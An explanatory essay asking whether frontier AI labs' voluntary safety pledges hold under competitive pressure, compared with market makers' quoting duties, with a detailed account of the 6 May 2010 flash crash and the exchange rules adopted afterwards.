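# Do voluntary AI safety commitments hold when competitive pressure spikes?

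## What market makers and AI labs each promise

A market maker is a trader who continuously offers both to buy and to sell a security, such as a company's shares, and earns the gap between the two prices. A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The two businesses have little in common, but other people rely on both to do things that cost little in ordinary times and a great deal in a crisis. Investors want a market maker to keep buying while prices collapse, and the public has an interest in a lab holding back a dangerous model even while its rivals release theirs.

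Stock exchanges pay traders to keep offering prices, and they oblige some traders to do so. Many of the paid traders left the market on 6 May 2010, when US share prices crashed and recovered within the hour, and the exchanges later tightened some of the traders' obligations. Frontier AI labs have mostly relied on promises, published since 2023, about what they will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. Nobody pays them to keep these promises and, until recently, no law required it. Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had since weakened or dropped promises to pause. The question is whether labs will keep such promises when competition suddenly sharpens, or abandon them as many paid traders abandoned the market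 in 2010.

### A market maker at work

Poser's 2021 paper for the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), *Market Makers in Financial Markets*, gives an example. A market maker offers to buy 300 shares at $100.00 and to sell 200 at $100.05. Another trader is bidding for 200 shares at $100.02. An investor wants to sell 400 shares immediately. The first 200 go to the trader at $100.02, and the market maker buys the other 200 at $100.00. If it can resell them at $100.02, it earns two cents a share, or $4. The investor has sold all 400 shares without waiting for someone who wanted that many.

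If the order is for 1,000 shares instead, the first trader takes 200, the market maker takes its full 300, a third buyer takes 100 at $99.98, and 400 shares remain on offer at $99.98. The market maker has paid $100.00 each for its 300 shares, while others are on offer for two cents less. It can hold its shares and hope the price recovers, match the lower price, or sell to the best remaining bidder at a loss.

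In both cases the market maker supplies liquidity, the ability to buy or sell a security at once without moving its price much. In his speech *The race to zero*, Haldane (2011), the Bank of England's director for financial stability, calls the gap between the buying and selling prices the market maker's "insurance premium". It covers the risk that the shares lose value before the market maker can sell them, and the risk that the other trader knows something the market maker does not.

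Market makers are needed all day because natural buyers and sellers rarely arrive together. According to Poser, roughly 30% of US-listed securities trade less than $500,000 worth a day. Poser argues that even the busiest stocks need a market maker, which some commentators doubt, because busy stocks also became harder to trade when the Covid-19 pandemic began in March 2020. The NYSE has an interest in this argument because it sells listings that come with a dedicated market maker, but two academic studies that Poser cites support it, finding that automated traders supply less liquidity and charge more for it in stressed markets.

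The service is most valuable when everyone is selling. Many small investors leave stop-loss orders, standing instructions to sell once a price falls below a set level. A fall can set off further sales, and if no one is bidding, those sales go through at whatever price remains. Schapiro (2010), then chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, points out in the speech *Strengthening Our Equity Market Structure* that investors who use these orders trust the market price to be real. A market maker who keeps bidding as prices fall helps to keep the market price real.

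Market making is also most expensive to provide in a sell-off. Poser lists four things that determine how wide a gap a market maker will set between its buying and selling prices: the shares it already holds, the balance of buyers and sellers, the direction of the price, and the news. In a sell-off, all four become unfavorable at once. Fair-weather liquidity is willingness to trade that is plentiful in calm markets and disappears under this kind of stress. Haldane says the liquidity that high-speed traders seem to offer in "peacetime" may be an illusion, because it vanishes in "wartime".

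### Paid, obliged or announced

Exchanges commonly encourage traders to keep quoting by offering a maker rebate, a small payment per share to whoever posted the order that another trader then traded against. If the rebate were a fifth of a cent, for illustration, it would come to 60 cents on the 300 shares in Poser's example. If the price drops ten cents before the market maker can resell, the loss is $30. Many exchanges pay more to traders who spend much of the day quoting at the national best bid and offer (NBBO), the highest buying price and lowest selling price available at a given moment across all US exchanges. Even traders who receive these larger payments, Poser notes, do not have to quote continuously, and firms that never registered as market makers may stop whenever conditions turn bad. A trader who does so has broken no promise, because the exchange was only paying for a service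 that the trader was free to stop providing.

An affirmative obligation is a duty to keep quoting prices whether or not it is profitable at that moment. Schapiro describes the old form, under which specialists on the main exchanges had to supply liquidity and keep prices from jumping. They also had negative obligations, such as a ban on selling aggressively into a falling market. Registered market makers today have a much lighter duty, but regulators monitor whether they meet it, and a firm that fails risks a penalty that does not depend on that day's share prices. Schapiro asked in 2010 whether firms that act as market makers in normal times should be obliged to give the market some support "in tough times".

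If a duty to quote is loosely worded, market makers can comply in name only. The SEC (2010) explains that they could do this with stub quotes, which are so far from the market price that they are not meant to trade. A stub quote might bid one cent for a share, or ask $100,000 for it. Market makers also get privileges in return for their obligations. For instance, registered firms are free from the usual rule that a trader must line up shares to borrow before selling short.

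The labs' public promises are backed mainly by their fear of losing the trust of the employees, customers and officials who heard them. Holden Karnofsky worked with the AI evaluation nonprofit METR in 2023 to develop the idea of such pledges and later advocated Anthropic's rewrite of its own. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he explains that the pledges never had to be ironclad, since a company would work hard to avoid the embarrassment of missing its own published standard. Anthropic (2026) offers some evidence for this, crediting its policy with pushing it to build better filters against chemical and biological misuse. But a company can weigh embarrassment against the disadvantages of delay, and can reduce it by explaining a change of mind candidly and well.

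Labs also control the terms of their pledges, which they wrote and can revise, whereas a market maker cannot rewrite its exchange's rulebook. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) compares several AI governance arrangements and rates the labs' voluntary commitments as the weakest in design, partly because labs revise them unilaterally and do not have to justify their safety decisions to any forum. Laws in California and the European Union have begun to attach duties to the documents labs publish, which brings some of these promises closer to obligations.

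### The if-then pledge

A safety framework is a document in which a lab publishes which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR counted twelve companies with such a framework. Most frameworks contain capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the lab must strengthen its safeguards. The thresholds most often concern help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research.

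Labs usually pledge that if a model can do X, then safeguard Y must be in place first. Karnofsky's 2024 primer on such pledges for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, gives an example. The "if" is a model that could coach a malicious person through making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. Karnofsky imagines someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise, and sets the bar at a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10%. The "then" has two parts. The lab may offer the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get that coaching, and it must store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal them. A lab that cannot yet do these things should not release the model or even keep a copy, so in practice it should stop development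 as soon as tests show the model getting close. A promise to stop training or releasing models until the required safeguards are in place is called a pause commitment, and it is the most demanding commitment a framework can contain.

A lab's if-then pledge is much harder to check than a market maker's promise. A registered market maker's duty applies throughout the trading day, and the exchange can see at any second whether the firm is quoting. An if-then pledge applies only once a model reaches the threshold, so several years of perfect compliance may show only that no model reached it. The lab also runs most of the tests that decide whether a model has reached it. Nobody can ask novices to build a weapon as a test, so labs rely on substitutes such as written questions or laboratory exercises with harmless materials. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026)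 adds that no standardised outside audits exist, and that frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical risk limits found in aviation and nuclear power. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the governance research centre GovAI, points out that if crossing a threshold triggers a costly pause, the lab has an incentive not to declare it crossed. Anthropic itself gave this as one reason for its rewrite.

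Some frameworks also contain a competitor clause, which makes a lab's safeguards depend on what rival labs do. Karnofsky's primer recommended such "escape clauses" for early voluntary pledges, so that careful labs would not lose the race to careless ones. Judging a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what already exists, can have a similar effect. Once a rival has released a comparable system, a lab can argue that its own release adds little, even though the total risk from all the systems has gone up.

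### When a promise counts as holding

Competition is constant on exchanges and among labs, but a pressure spike is a short period in which keeping a promise does a firm much more harm than usual. For a market maker, it is the minutes in which prices fall so fast that almost every purchase loses money. For a lab, it is the weeks or months in which a rival has released, or is about to release, a clearly stronger model, and every week of delay loses the lab customers, investors and staff. OpenAI anticipated this problem in its charter, where it expressed concern about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions", as *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) notes.

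A spike in competitive pressure differs from the gradual decline that *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* describes, in which one lab lowers its standards and market incentives lead the others to follow, even without a crisis. To count as evidence about a spike, a case should involve a specific move by a rival on a known date. Such a move is easy to identify on an exchange, where the price record shows the minute it happened, but among labs it is often a matter of judgement.

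A promise holds if whoever made it gave something up to keep it, and neither broke it nor rewrote it just before it would have applied. A lab whose models never came near a threshold has an untested promise, however sincere. A lab that postpones a release it wasn't ready to make has given up nothing. Keeping only the letter of a promise doesn't count either, as when a market maker posts stub quotes far from the market price, or a lab avoids a threshold by choosing not to test for it properly.

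Revisions are hard to judge. METR found that all twelve frameworks allow for revision, as one would expect given how little anyone knew about testing these models in 2023. The exchanges also rewrote rules after the 2010 crash, and made them stricter. Commenters on the forum LessWrong, replying to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. Karnofsky answered that people should expect a completely new kind of risk management to change dramatically. Both sides have a point, and the disagreement is hard to settle in general, but it is easier to settle for a particular revision by looking at when and why the lab made it.

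If a lab changes its commitments long before any model approaches a threshold, and tightens some terms while loosening others, it looks like learning. If it only loosens them, as a model nears the threshold and a rival pulls ahead, it looks much more like a trader cancelling bids. The lab's stated reasons help with the cases in between. Finding that its tests measure a risk poorly would be a reason to revise even if the lab had no rivals, while the fact that rivals will not wait is a reason only in a race. A lab may be honest in giving the second reason, just as a trader may have sound grounds for leaving a falling market, but its promise has still failed to hold. Anthropic gave both kinds of reason when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. It had found its capability thresholds far more ambiguous than it anticipated, and it judged that some of the stronger safeguards might be impossible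 without collective action.

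## Paid market making and its withdrawal in the 2010 flash crash

Many of the firms that quoted prices on US exchanges in May 2010 were paid to do so but had no obligation to keep quoting. The way the exchanges paid them partly explains the flash crash on May 6.

An exchange usually funds maker rebates by charging the other side of the trade. A trader who posts an order to buy 100 shares at $50.00 is "making" a price, and whoever sells to that order is "taking" it. The exchange charges the taker a fee, passes most of it to the maker and keeps the rest. US rules at the time capped the taker's fee at 0.3 cents a share, which left little room for a generous rebate. Exchanges considered rebates worthwhile because many venues traded the same shares, and brokers generally had to send an order to whichever venue showed the best price. Tight quotes therefore helped an exchange attract orders.

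### What the New York Stock Exchange asked and paid

The NYSE built a formal programme on this idea in October 2008. Its filing in the Federal Register (2008), the US government's official journal, set up a class of firms called supplemental liquidity providers. These firms would trade electronically with their own money alongside the exchange's designated market makers, who had heavier duties. The exchange assigned each firm a list of shares, drawn at first from the 500 most active on the exchange.

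A firm received 0.15 cents for every share that traded against one of its posted orders, provided it had quoted at the national best bid or offer for an average of at least 3% of the trading day that month. It had to average 5% to stay in the programme. Its quotes could be as small as one round lot, normally 100 shares.

How the exchange calculated the average matters more than the percentage. Each day, it averaged the share of the day a firm spent at the best bid and the share it spent at the best offer, so a firm at the best bid for 4% of the day and at the best offer for 6% scored 5%. The exchange then averaged those daily scores over the month. Since a US trading day lasts 390 minutes, a firm could meet the requirement by spending about 20 minutes a day at the best price on each side of the market, at times it chose.

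So a firm that scored 6% on twenty days and did not quote at all on the twenty-first would still average 5.7%. A firm could also pass without bidding, since quoting at the best offer for 10% of the day and never at the best bid averages 5%. It could therefore qualify on a day of falling prices by offering only to sell.

The penalties were mild. A firm that averaged less than 3% in a particular share lost that month's rebate on it. If a firm missed 5% for three months in a row, the exchange could revoke its status. A firm could also leave at any time by giving notice, and its duties ended within 30 days. A supplemental liquidity provider could therefore stay out of the market for an entire crash and remain in good standing.

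The 5% figure still applied on 6 May 2010. The exchange did not propose a higher one until September, according to a notice on the legal site Justia (2010). The amended text of the SEC's *Rule 107B. Supplemental Liquidity Providers* sets it at 10%. The programme began as a six-month pilot and was still running in 2015, when the exchange asked the SEC to make it permanent.

### The market maker's sum

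A firm deciding whether to post a price can estimate what it stands to earn on each share:

expected profit per share = half the spread + rebate − loss to better-informed traders − cost of holding stock

The spread is the gap between the firm's buying and selling prices. The firm earns half of it on each trade, so buying a $50.00 share for $49.99 makes it a cent. The spread has to cover the risk of both losses, and the cost of holding stock also includes the money the firm ties up until it can resell.

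The numbers below are illustrative, except for the rebate, which comes from the New York programme. They are for a $50 share with a spread of 2 cents in a calm minute and 20 cents in a panic.

| Cents per share | Calm minute | Panic minute |
|---|---|---|
| Half the spread | +1.00 | +10.00 |
| Rebate | +0.15 | +0.15 |
| Loss to better-informed traders | −0.70 | −19.00 |
| Cost of holding stock | −0.20 | −5.00 |
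| Expected profit | +0.25 | −13.85 |

The 19 cents is based on the worst of the crash, when index futures fell about 3% in four minutes. At that pace, a $50 share loses about 37 cents a minute, and the example assumes that the firm needs half a minute to find a buyer.

In the calm minute, the rebate makes up more than half of the firm's profit. Without it the firm would clear a tenth of a cent a share, and would probably quote a wider spread or put its money elsewhere. But the rebate is fixed, while the losses grow with the speed of the fall. In the panic minute, the rebate covers less than 1% of the firm's costs. To break even the firm would need about 14 cents a share, more than ninety times what the exchange paid. The exchange could not have collected that much from takers, whose fees were capped at 0.3 cents a share.

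On these numbers, the firm could stay in the market and cover its costs by charging a spread of about 48 cents, and some firms did widen their spreads on 6 May without leaving. But a firm can only choose a spread if it can estimate its likely loss, and many firms could not do that on the afternoon of the crash.

A market maker might also stay in the market to protect its future income. Suppose it earns $1,500 a day in rebates on a million shares. If it bought a million shares during the panic at a loss of 13.85 cents each, it would lose $138,500, or about 92 trading days of rebates. So a firm might have left even if it expected the exchange to expel it for doing so, and under the New York programme firms did not face expulsion for leaving for a single afternoon.

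### From 2:32 to 2:45

The trouble started in the E-mini S&P 500, a futures contract that tracks an index of 500 large US companies and trades in Chicago on an exchange run by CME Group. In May 2010 one contract represented about $55,000 worth of shares. Staff from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures, and the SEC reconstructed the day together. They issued *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) within two weeks, and a much fuller joint report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, on 30 September.

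Investors were worried that day about Greece's debts. According to the September report, the Dow Jones index of leading shares was down about 2.5% by 2:30 p.m. New York time. Liquidity had also thinned before the crash began. Early in the morning, traders were offering to buy nearly $6 billion worth of E-mini contracts at prices near the market. By mid-afternoon, that had fallen by more than half, to $2.65 billion.

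At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, so that profit on the futures would offset its losses if the shares it owned fell. It used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no price limit and no minimum time. The sale took about twenty minutes. An earlier sale by the same company, which combined manual trading with programs that took price and time into account, had needed more than five hours to reach 75,000 contracts.

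High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, were among the first to buy. They built up a combined holding of about 3,300 futures contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44. The price fell about 3% in those four minutes. Arbitrageurs, who profit by buying at a lower price in one market and selling at a higher price in another, bought the falling futures and sold shares and funds tracking the same index, which spread the fall to the stock market.

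The selling program made the crash worse in a way its users probably never intended. It treated trading volume as a measure of demand and sold faster as volume rose, but volume was soaring because high-frequency traders were passing the same contracts back and forth among themselves. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 they traded over 27,000 contracts, about half of the total, while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings. Hardly any buyers meant to keep what they bought, and offers to buy E-mini contracts had shrunk to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level.

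At 2:45:28 CME's computers stopped trading in the E-mini contract for five seconds. This automatic check, called "stop logic", acts when the next trade would set off a chain of stop-loss orders and carry the price outside a fixed range, which for the E-mini was six index points either way. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price steadied and then began to climb. Replying to the September report, CME said the pause had given traders time to enter, change or cancel orders, and urged other markets to adopt something similar (quoted in the blog Misunderstood Finance, 2010). CME had an interest in praising its own system, but the timing supports its account.

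By then the fund company's program had sold about 35,000 contracts. It sold the remaining 40,000 or so in the next few minutes, while the price was rising, so the size of the sale cannot fully explain the fall. Buyers returned partly because prices were now low enough to attract them and partly because the five-second pause had given them time to assess the market.

### How shares came to trade at a cent

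While futures recovered, many individual shares kept falling. By CME Group's own account, Procter & Gamble, which had traded above $60 earlier that day, hit $39.37 at 2:47:15, almost two minutes after futures had reopened, and the consulting firm Accenture traded at one cent at 2:47:54.

Part of the reason was that exchanges reacted to the fall differently. The NYSE had a mechanism that slowed trading in a share after a sharp move so that new buyers could arrive. Other venues kept trading at full speed, and orders that could not trade in New York went to them, where there might be even fewer buyers. Some traders told CFTC and SEC staff that the slowdown had drained liquidity from the market, while others thought it had helped by letting buyers gather. Shortly before 2:40, two exchanges had also stopped sending orders to NYSE Arca, an electronic exchange, because it was slow to reply. NYSE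 Arca was the main listing venue for almost all exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of shares that trade like a single share. These funds made up about 70% of the securities whose trades the exchanges later cancelled after falls of 60% or more.

At the same time, wholesale firms that normally fill small investors' orders from their own inventory began sending most of those orders to the public exchanges, which added to the selling there.

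Accenture's price collapsed because of two ordinary features of the market. Many investors, including those with stop-loss orders, had in effect told their brokers to sell at the best price available, with no lower limit. Market makers also had stub quotes far below the real bids, some at one cent. On a normal day, sell orders trade against the real bids and never get near the stubs. When firms cancelled their real bids, sell orders used up the few that remained within seconds, and the computers matched the next orders with the stubs, which were then the best bids in the market. The same thing happened in reverse to buyers, some of whose orders traded at $100,000 a share because the only offers left were stubs at that price.

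According to CFTC and SEC staff, short sellers, who sell borrowed shares, accounted for about 70% of the trades against stub quotes between 2:45 and 2:50 and about 90% in the next five minutes. A sensible short seller would not knowingly sell a share for a cent, so these were presumably automated orders that, like the fund company's program, were placed without regard to price.

The damage was severe but limited to a small share of trades. According to the September report, about 2 billion shares changed hands between 2:40 and 3:00, over 98% of them within 10% of their 2:40 price. But investors also made more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, at prices 60% or more away from their 2:40 levels. After the close the exchanges agreed to cancel those trades and let the rest stand, so an investor who had sold at 59% below the 2:40 price got nothing back.

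### Why the firms stopped

For the September report, the staff interviewed a range of large trading firms. Many said their systems had built-in limits that halted trading when prices moved too far too fast, and that these limits tripped at about 2:45. People then had to decide whether to switch the systems back on.

Trading firms worried that such a rapid fall in prices might be a fault in the data feed, and that trading on false prices could lose them a great deal in seconds. The moves had pushed some firms close to their internal limits on risk and position size, and had reduced the day's profits. Some firms doubted that their computers could handle the number of orders. Others feared that a catastrophe had happened and they had not yet heard about it. A significant number withdrew completely. Some went back to trading by hand, but volume had risen nearly tenfold and they could keep up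 with only a few stocks.

Firms also feared that the exchanges would cancel their trades. Suppose a share stood at $40 at 2:40, and a market maker bought 100 shares at $15 and resold them two minutes later at $30, for an apparent profit of $1,500. Because $15 is more than 60% below $40, the exchanges would cancel the purchase but let the sale stand. The firm would then owe 100 shares it did not have and would have to buy them at about $40, for a loss of $1,000. The market needed firms to buy at the very bottom, but those trades were the most likely to backfire. No firm could know during the crash what cutoff the exchanges would set.

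The reasons firms gave in interviews deserve some skepticism, because the firms were explaining themselves to regulators who were weighing new rules, and a data problem sounds better than a wish to avoid losses. Still, the reasons fit the sum above better than they might seem to. A firm that cannot trust its prices, or does not know whether its trades will stand, cannot estimate the last two terms, and a payment of 0.15 cents does not help it do so. Some of these worries, such as unreliable data, would trouble a firm with a duty to quote just as much.

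### What high-frequency traders did

*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues, 2010), the most detailed study of the futures market, used records that identify who was behind each trade. It sorted the more than 15,000 accounts that traded the E-mini on 6 May into six groups. Only 16 were high-frequency traders, the most active of the accounts that bought and sold all day while holding very little at any moment. Another 179 were slower intermediaries. The other four groups were longer-term buyers, longer-term sellers, small traders, and a mixed group that traded opportunistically.

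Those 16 accounts handled about 29% of the day's volume, down from an average of about 34% over the previous three days. The economists concluded that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash, but that their response to the selling made the swings worse. In the later version, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2017, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues emphasized instead that these firms kept to their usual trading pattern when prices fell, buying a little, holding it briefly and selling it.

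The futures market complicates the account of paid traders withdrawing. The fastest firms there had no formal duty to make a market, and they stayed and traded heavily, but they would not hold more contracts than usual. According to the September report, long-term sellers sold about 30,000 more contracts between 2:32 and 2:45 than long-term buyers bought. High-frequency traders held about 3,300 at their peak, and would have had to hold nine times as many to fill the gap. Kyle (2014), in a set of lecture slides titled *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, argues that their holdings were too small to have caused or prevented the crash. Haldane's phrase about liquidity that exists only in peacetime fits them in one respect, because their trading made the market look deep but provided almost no capacity to absorb a large seller.

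The study covers only one futures contract, while the worst prices were in individual shares, where firms did withdraw. It was also not an independent check on the official account, because Kirilenko had been a full-time employee of the CFTC, one of the investigating regulators, and Kyle had been a contractor there. They got the data through those positions.

### The argument over causes

Nobody disputes that buyers were scarce, but there is disagreement about what set off the fall, starting with the role of the fund company's order. Press reports soon identified the seller as Waddell & Reed, a fund manager in Kansas. *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*, an article in the derivatives trade publication FOW, reports the firm's defence that its sale was about 1% of the day's volume and that the market would normally have absorbed it easily. CFTC and SEC staff partly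 agreed, noting in May that this trader and others had made hedging sales of similar size before. CME made much the same case for its customer after the September report.

A sell order equal to 1% of a day's volume is a much larger share of trading when a program executes it in twenty minutes of a nervous afternoon. In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) found "no one culprit", pointing to bad news from Europe and to liquidity that was drying up before the order arrived. That reading fits the timeline best. The order would probably have gone unnoticed on a quieter day, and without it the market might have closed 3% down and the day been forgotten.

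In April 2015, British police arrested Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, at the request of US prosecutors. They accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders you intend to cancel before they trade, to make others believe there are more sellers than there are. According to the CFTC's complaint, Sarao's false orders on 6 May 2010 were worth between $170 million and $200 million and at times made up more than a fifth of the sell orders in the E-mini order book. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, and in 2020 a judge in Chicago sentenced him to a year of home detention.

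Sarao's guilty plea established that he spoofed the market, but not that the spoofing caused the crash. He cancelled the last of his large false orders at about 2:40, just before the steepest part of the fall. The orders might still have scared off buyers earlier, when market depth was shrinking, and prosecutors argued that they contributed to the imbalance. In 2017, the economists Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin reconstructed the crash from more detailed data than the regulators had published and found that spoofing was not the cause. They blamed market conditions that day combined with a large sell order executed in an unusually disruptive way, which is close to what the regulators' staff had concluded in 2010.

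## The quoting rules exchanges adopted after the crash

Until 2008, every share listed on the New York Stock Exchange had a specialist, a trader on the exchange floor who set its opening price, quoted bids and offers through the day and matched buyers with sellers. When sell orders outpaced buy orders, specialists had to use their own firm's money to narrow the gap, as CNNMoney's *The role of specialists at the NYSE* (2001) explains. The rules that exchanges wrote after the 2010 crash required much less.

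### From specialists to designated market makers

Federal rules added a negative obligation to this affirmative one. So far as practicable, specialists were not to trade for their own firm except to keep the market orderly. Exchange rules also gave customers' orders priority, so a specialist who wanted to buy at $50.00 had to wait until the exchange had filled every customer order on its book at that price. In return, specialists knew more than anyone else about the trading in their shares, and in the later years the exchange's computers showed them each incoming order in advance. The exchange did not always enforce these rules well, and at times failed to investigate signs that specialists were breaking them.

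By 2008 electronic trading had removed most of the specialists' advantage. The NYSE argued that up-to-date prices, once known only on the floor, were now available everywhere, and that it no longer dominated trading in many of its own listed shares. On 24 October 2008 the SEC approved the exchange's plan to replace specialists with designated market makers. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2008) sets out the terms.

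Designated market makers had to match the best bid or offer in the country for a minimum part of the day, averaged over a month. The minimum was 10% for stocks that traded fewer than a million shares a day and 5% for busier ones, roughly what the exchange expected of the supplemental firms it merely paid. The exchange later raised these minimums to 15% and 10%.

The heavier part of designated market makers' duty was harder to measure. They had to hold a minimum amount of capital and use it when buyers or sellers were missing. After some trades they had to post new orders on the other side of the market, so a firm that had just bought up the shares on offer might have to offer some itself. The exchange compared their trading with a daily guideline for each share and could refer a firm that missed it for discipline. But the rule was loosely worded. It required a firm to keep the market orderly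 only "in so far as reasonably practicable", and described trading when supply and demand diverged as only "commonly desirable". A firm that stopped buying in a crash could argue that buying would have been unreasonable.

The exchange gave designated market makers privileges to match their obligations. Suppose a seller sends in 600 shares at a price where outside customers want 1,000, the market maker also wants 1,000, and nobody else is bidding or has priority. A specialist would have bought none of the shares, but a designated market maker buys 300. Designated market makers were also exempt from the negative obligation, though they lost the advance look at orders. Euromoney's *Exchanges* adds that they would earn trading rewards for quoting, and that the exchange could exclude firms that missed their thresholds when it assigned new shares. Supplemental firms could lose only their rebates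 and their place in the programme.

### Five-minute pauses

The first reform after the crash of 6 May 2010 was a trading pause, not a quoting rule. On 10 June the SEC (2010) approved rules that stopped trading in a share for five minutes if its price had moved 10% or more in the previous five. The pause applied at every US venue at once, whereas the NYSE had slowed trading on its own during the crash.

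The rules began as a six-month pilot covering the shares in the S&P 500. By the autumn the exchanges had added the Russell 1000, an index of about a thousand of the largest US companies, and some exchange-traded funds.

A pause gives buyers time to find out why a price has dropped, as the five-second stop in the futures market seems to have done. But nobody has to buy when trading restarts. The pause also came too late to prevent the trades that triggered it.

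The SEC also made the exchanges clarify in advance when they would cancel trades, which dealt with one of the fears that had driven firms out of the market in May.

### The end of the one-cent bid

At the time of the crash, NYSE Arca had a ready-made order for posting stub quotes, called the "standard Q". It placed a bid at one cent and an offer at twice the previous day's closing price.

In September 2010, nine exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, proposed to end the practice. The SEC received no comments on the proposed rules. It approved them in an order dated 5 November, announced the approval on 8 November, and set 6 December as the starting date. The rules, as printed in the Federal Register (2010), require market makers to quote continuously on both sides of the market during regular trading hours, within a set percentage of the national best bid and offer.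 A quote may drift a further 1.5 percentage points before the firm has to replace it.

| Shares and time of day | Limit for a new quote | Firm must replace it at | Lowest new bid if the best bid is $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares in the pause programme, 9:45 a.m. to 3:35 p.m. | 8% | 9.5% | $92 |
| The same shares, before 9:45 a.m. and after 3:35 p.m. | 20% | 21.5% | $80 |
| All other exchange-listed shares | 30% | 31.5% | $70 |

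Because the gap may drift up to 9.5%, firms don't have to adjust their quotes every time the price moves. A firm bidding $92 can leave its bid alone until the best bid rises to about $101.66. The gap is then 9.5%, and the firm must raise its bid to within 8% again. In a falling market the gap shrinks, and the firm may lower its bid whenever it likes.

If there is no national best bid or offer (NBBO), the market maker measures its quote's distance from the last sale price. The duty to quote stops during a trading halt or pause and resumes only after the first ordinary trade on the stock's main listing exchange. The SEC reasoned that market makers should have time to absorb important news before they quote. On the NYSE, a quote for 100 shares is normally enough to meet the duty.

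The rule's weakness is that it ties a market maker's minimum bid to the NBBO, which falls as firms lower their own bids. When the best bid is $100, an 8% limit means that a market maker must bid at least $92. If the best bid falls to $60, the minimum is $55.20. A firm that is quick enough can cancel its $92 bid and post one at $55.20 without buying any shares.

On its own, the rule would let even a small seller push the price down a long way. Suppose only one market maker is still bidding, at $92 for 100 shares. Once someone sells it 100 shares, the firm can base its next bid on that sale, because there are no other bids, and offer $84.64. If the selling continues in lots of 100, the eleventh sale is at $39.96, after only 1,100 shares. With a 30% limit, the third sale is at $34.30. The pause would interrupt the first sequence at the second sale, because the price would have dropped more than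 10%, but in December 2010 the shares with the 30% limit had no pause.

Nasdaq and its sister exchange BX made the duty very easy to meet. Their computers would post a compliant quote for each market maker and move it away if the market came too close. For example, an automatic bid of $92 would stay in place while the best bid was $100. Once the best bid fell to about $95.83, only 4% above the automatic bid, the computers would replace the automatic bid with one 8% below the market, at about $88.17. Sellers could reach such a bid only if the price dropped too suddenly for the system to move it. Market makers could still enter better quotes themselves, and on a normal day competition gave them a reason to.

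The rule did achieve its narrow purpose. When Schapiro announced it, she promised only a lower risk of trades at "irrational prices". On 6 May, an order that used up all the real bids in a $40 share could trade at one cent. Under the new rule, it would reach a bid of about $36.80, so an investor with a stop-loss order would get a poor price rather than lose nearly everything.

But the November rule left the same gap as the New York payment programme. Firms had to quote prices all day, though their quotes could be up to 8% away from the best price. A firm could meet both requirements and still buy almost nothing in a crash.

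### Price bands

In April 2011 the exchanges proposed replacing the pauses with a mechanism called limit up-limit down (LULD), which would block extreme trades before they happened. According to the LULD Plan's website, the SEC approved it as a pilot on 31 May 2012 and made it permanent on 11 April 2019.

Under the plan text attached to the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), a central data processor averages a share's trade prices over the previous five minutes and sets price bands above and below that average. It publishes new bands only when the average has moved by at least 1%, and keeps each set for at least 30 seconds. For the most heavily traded shares priced above $3, the bands are 5% from the average, or 10% in the last 25 minutes of the trading day.

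If the average is $100, the lower band is $95, and nobody may trade below it. If sellers are offering shares at $95 and nobody will pay that much, the share enters a "limit state" for up to 15 seconds. If buyers take all the shares on offer at $95, or the sellers cancel their offers, trading continues with new bands. Otherwise the exchange that lists the share pauses trading everywhere for five minutes, then tries to restart trading with an auction. The bands do not limit the auction price, which becomes the reference for the next bands.

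Like the quoting rule, the bands follow the market down, but they follow a five-minute average and stop trading when buyers run out. If each auction reopened a share exactly at its lower band, a fall from $100 to $60 would take ten pauses and nearly an hour. In 2010 some shares fell much further in a few minutes. When the SEC made the plan permanent, it distinguished mistaken trades and momentary gaps in liquidity from "more fundamental price moves". The pauses are meant to accommodate those larger moves, so the plan never committed exchanges to holding prices up.

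The bands also left the quoting rule with little effect on trading in large companies' shares. When the best bid and the five-minute average are both $100, a market maker may comply by bidding $92, but no trade is allowed below $95, so nobody can sell to it at that price. The band now protects investors from absurd prices, but neither rule requires anyone to buy at $95.

### Duties that regulators considered

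None of these reforms required high-frequency firms to stay in a falling market. When the SEC (2010) announced the ban on stub quotes, Schapiro said it was still looking at "other potential obligations for market participants". In February 2011 a panel of experts advising the SEC and the CFTC recommended that the SEC study incentives or rules to make firms with market-making strategies regularly quote prices reasonably related to the market. It also suggested examining fees and rebates that would vary with demand, as electricity prices do at peak hours. Unlike a fixed rebate, one of this kind might have risen in a panic. The SEC adopted neither idea as a general rule.

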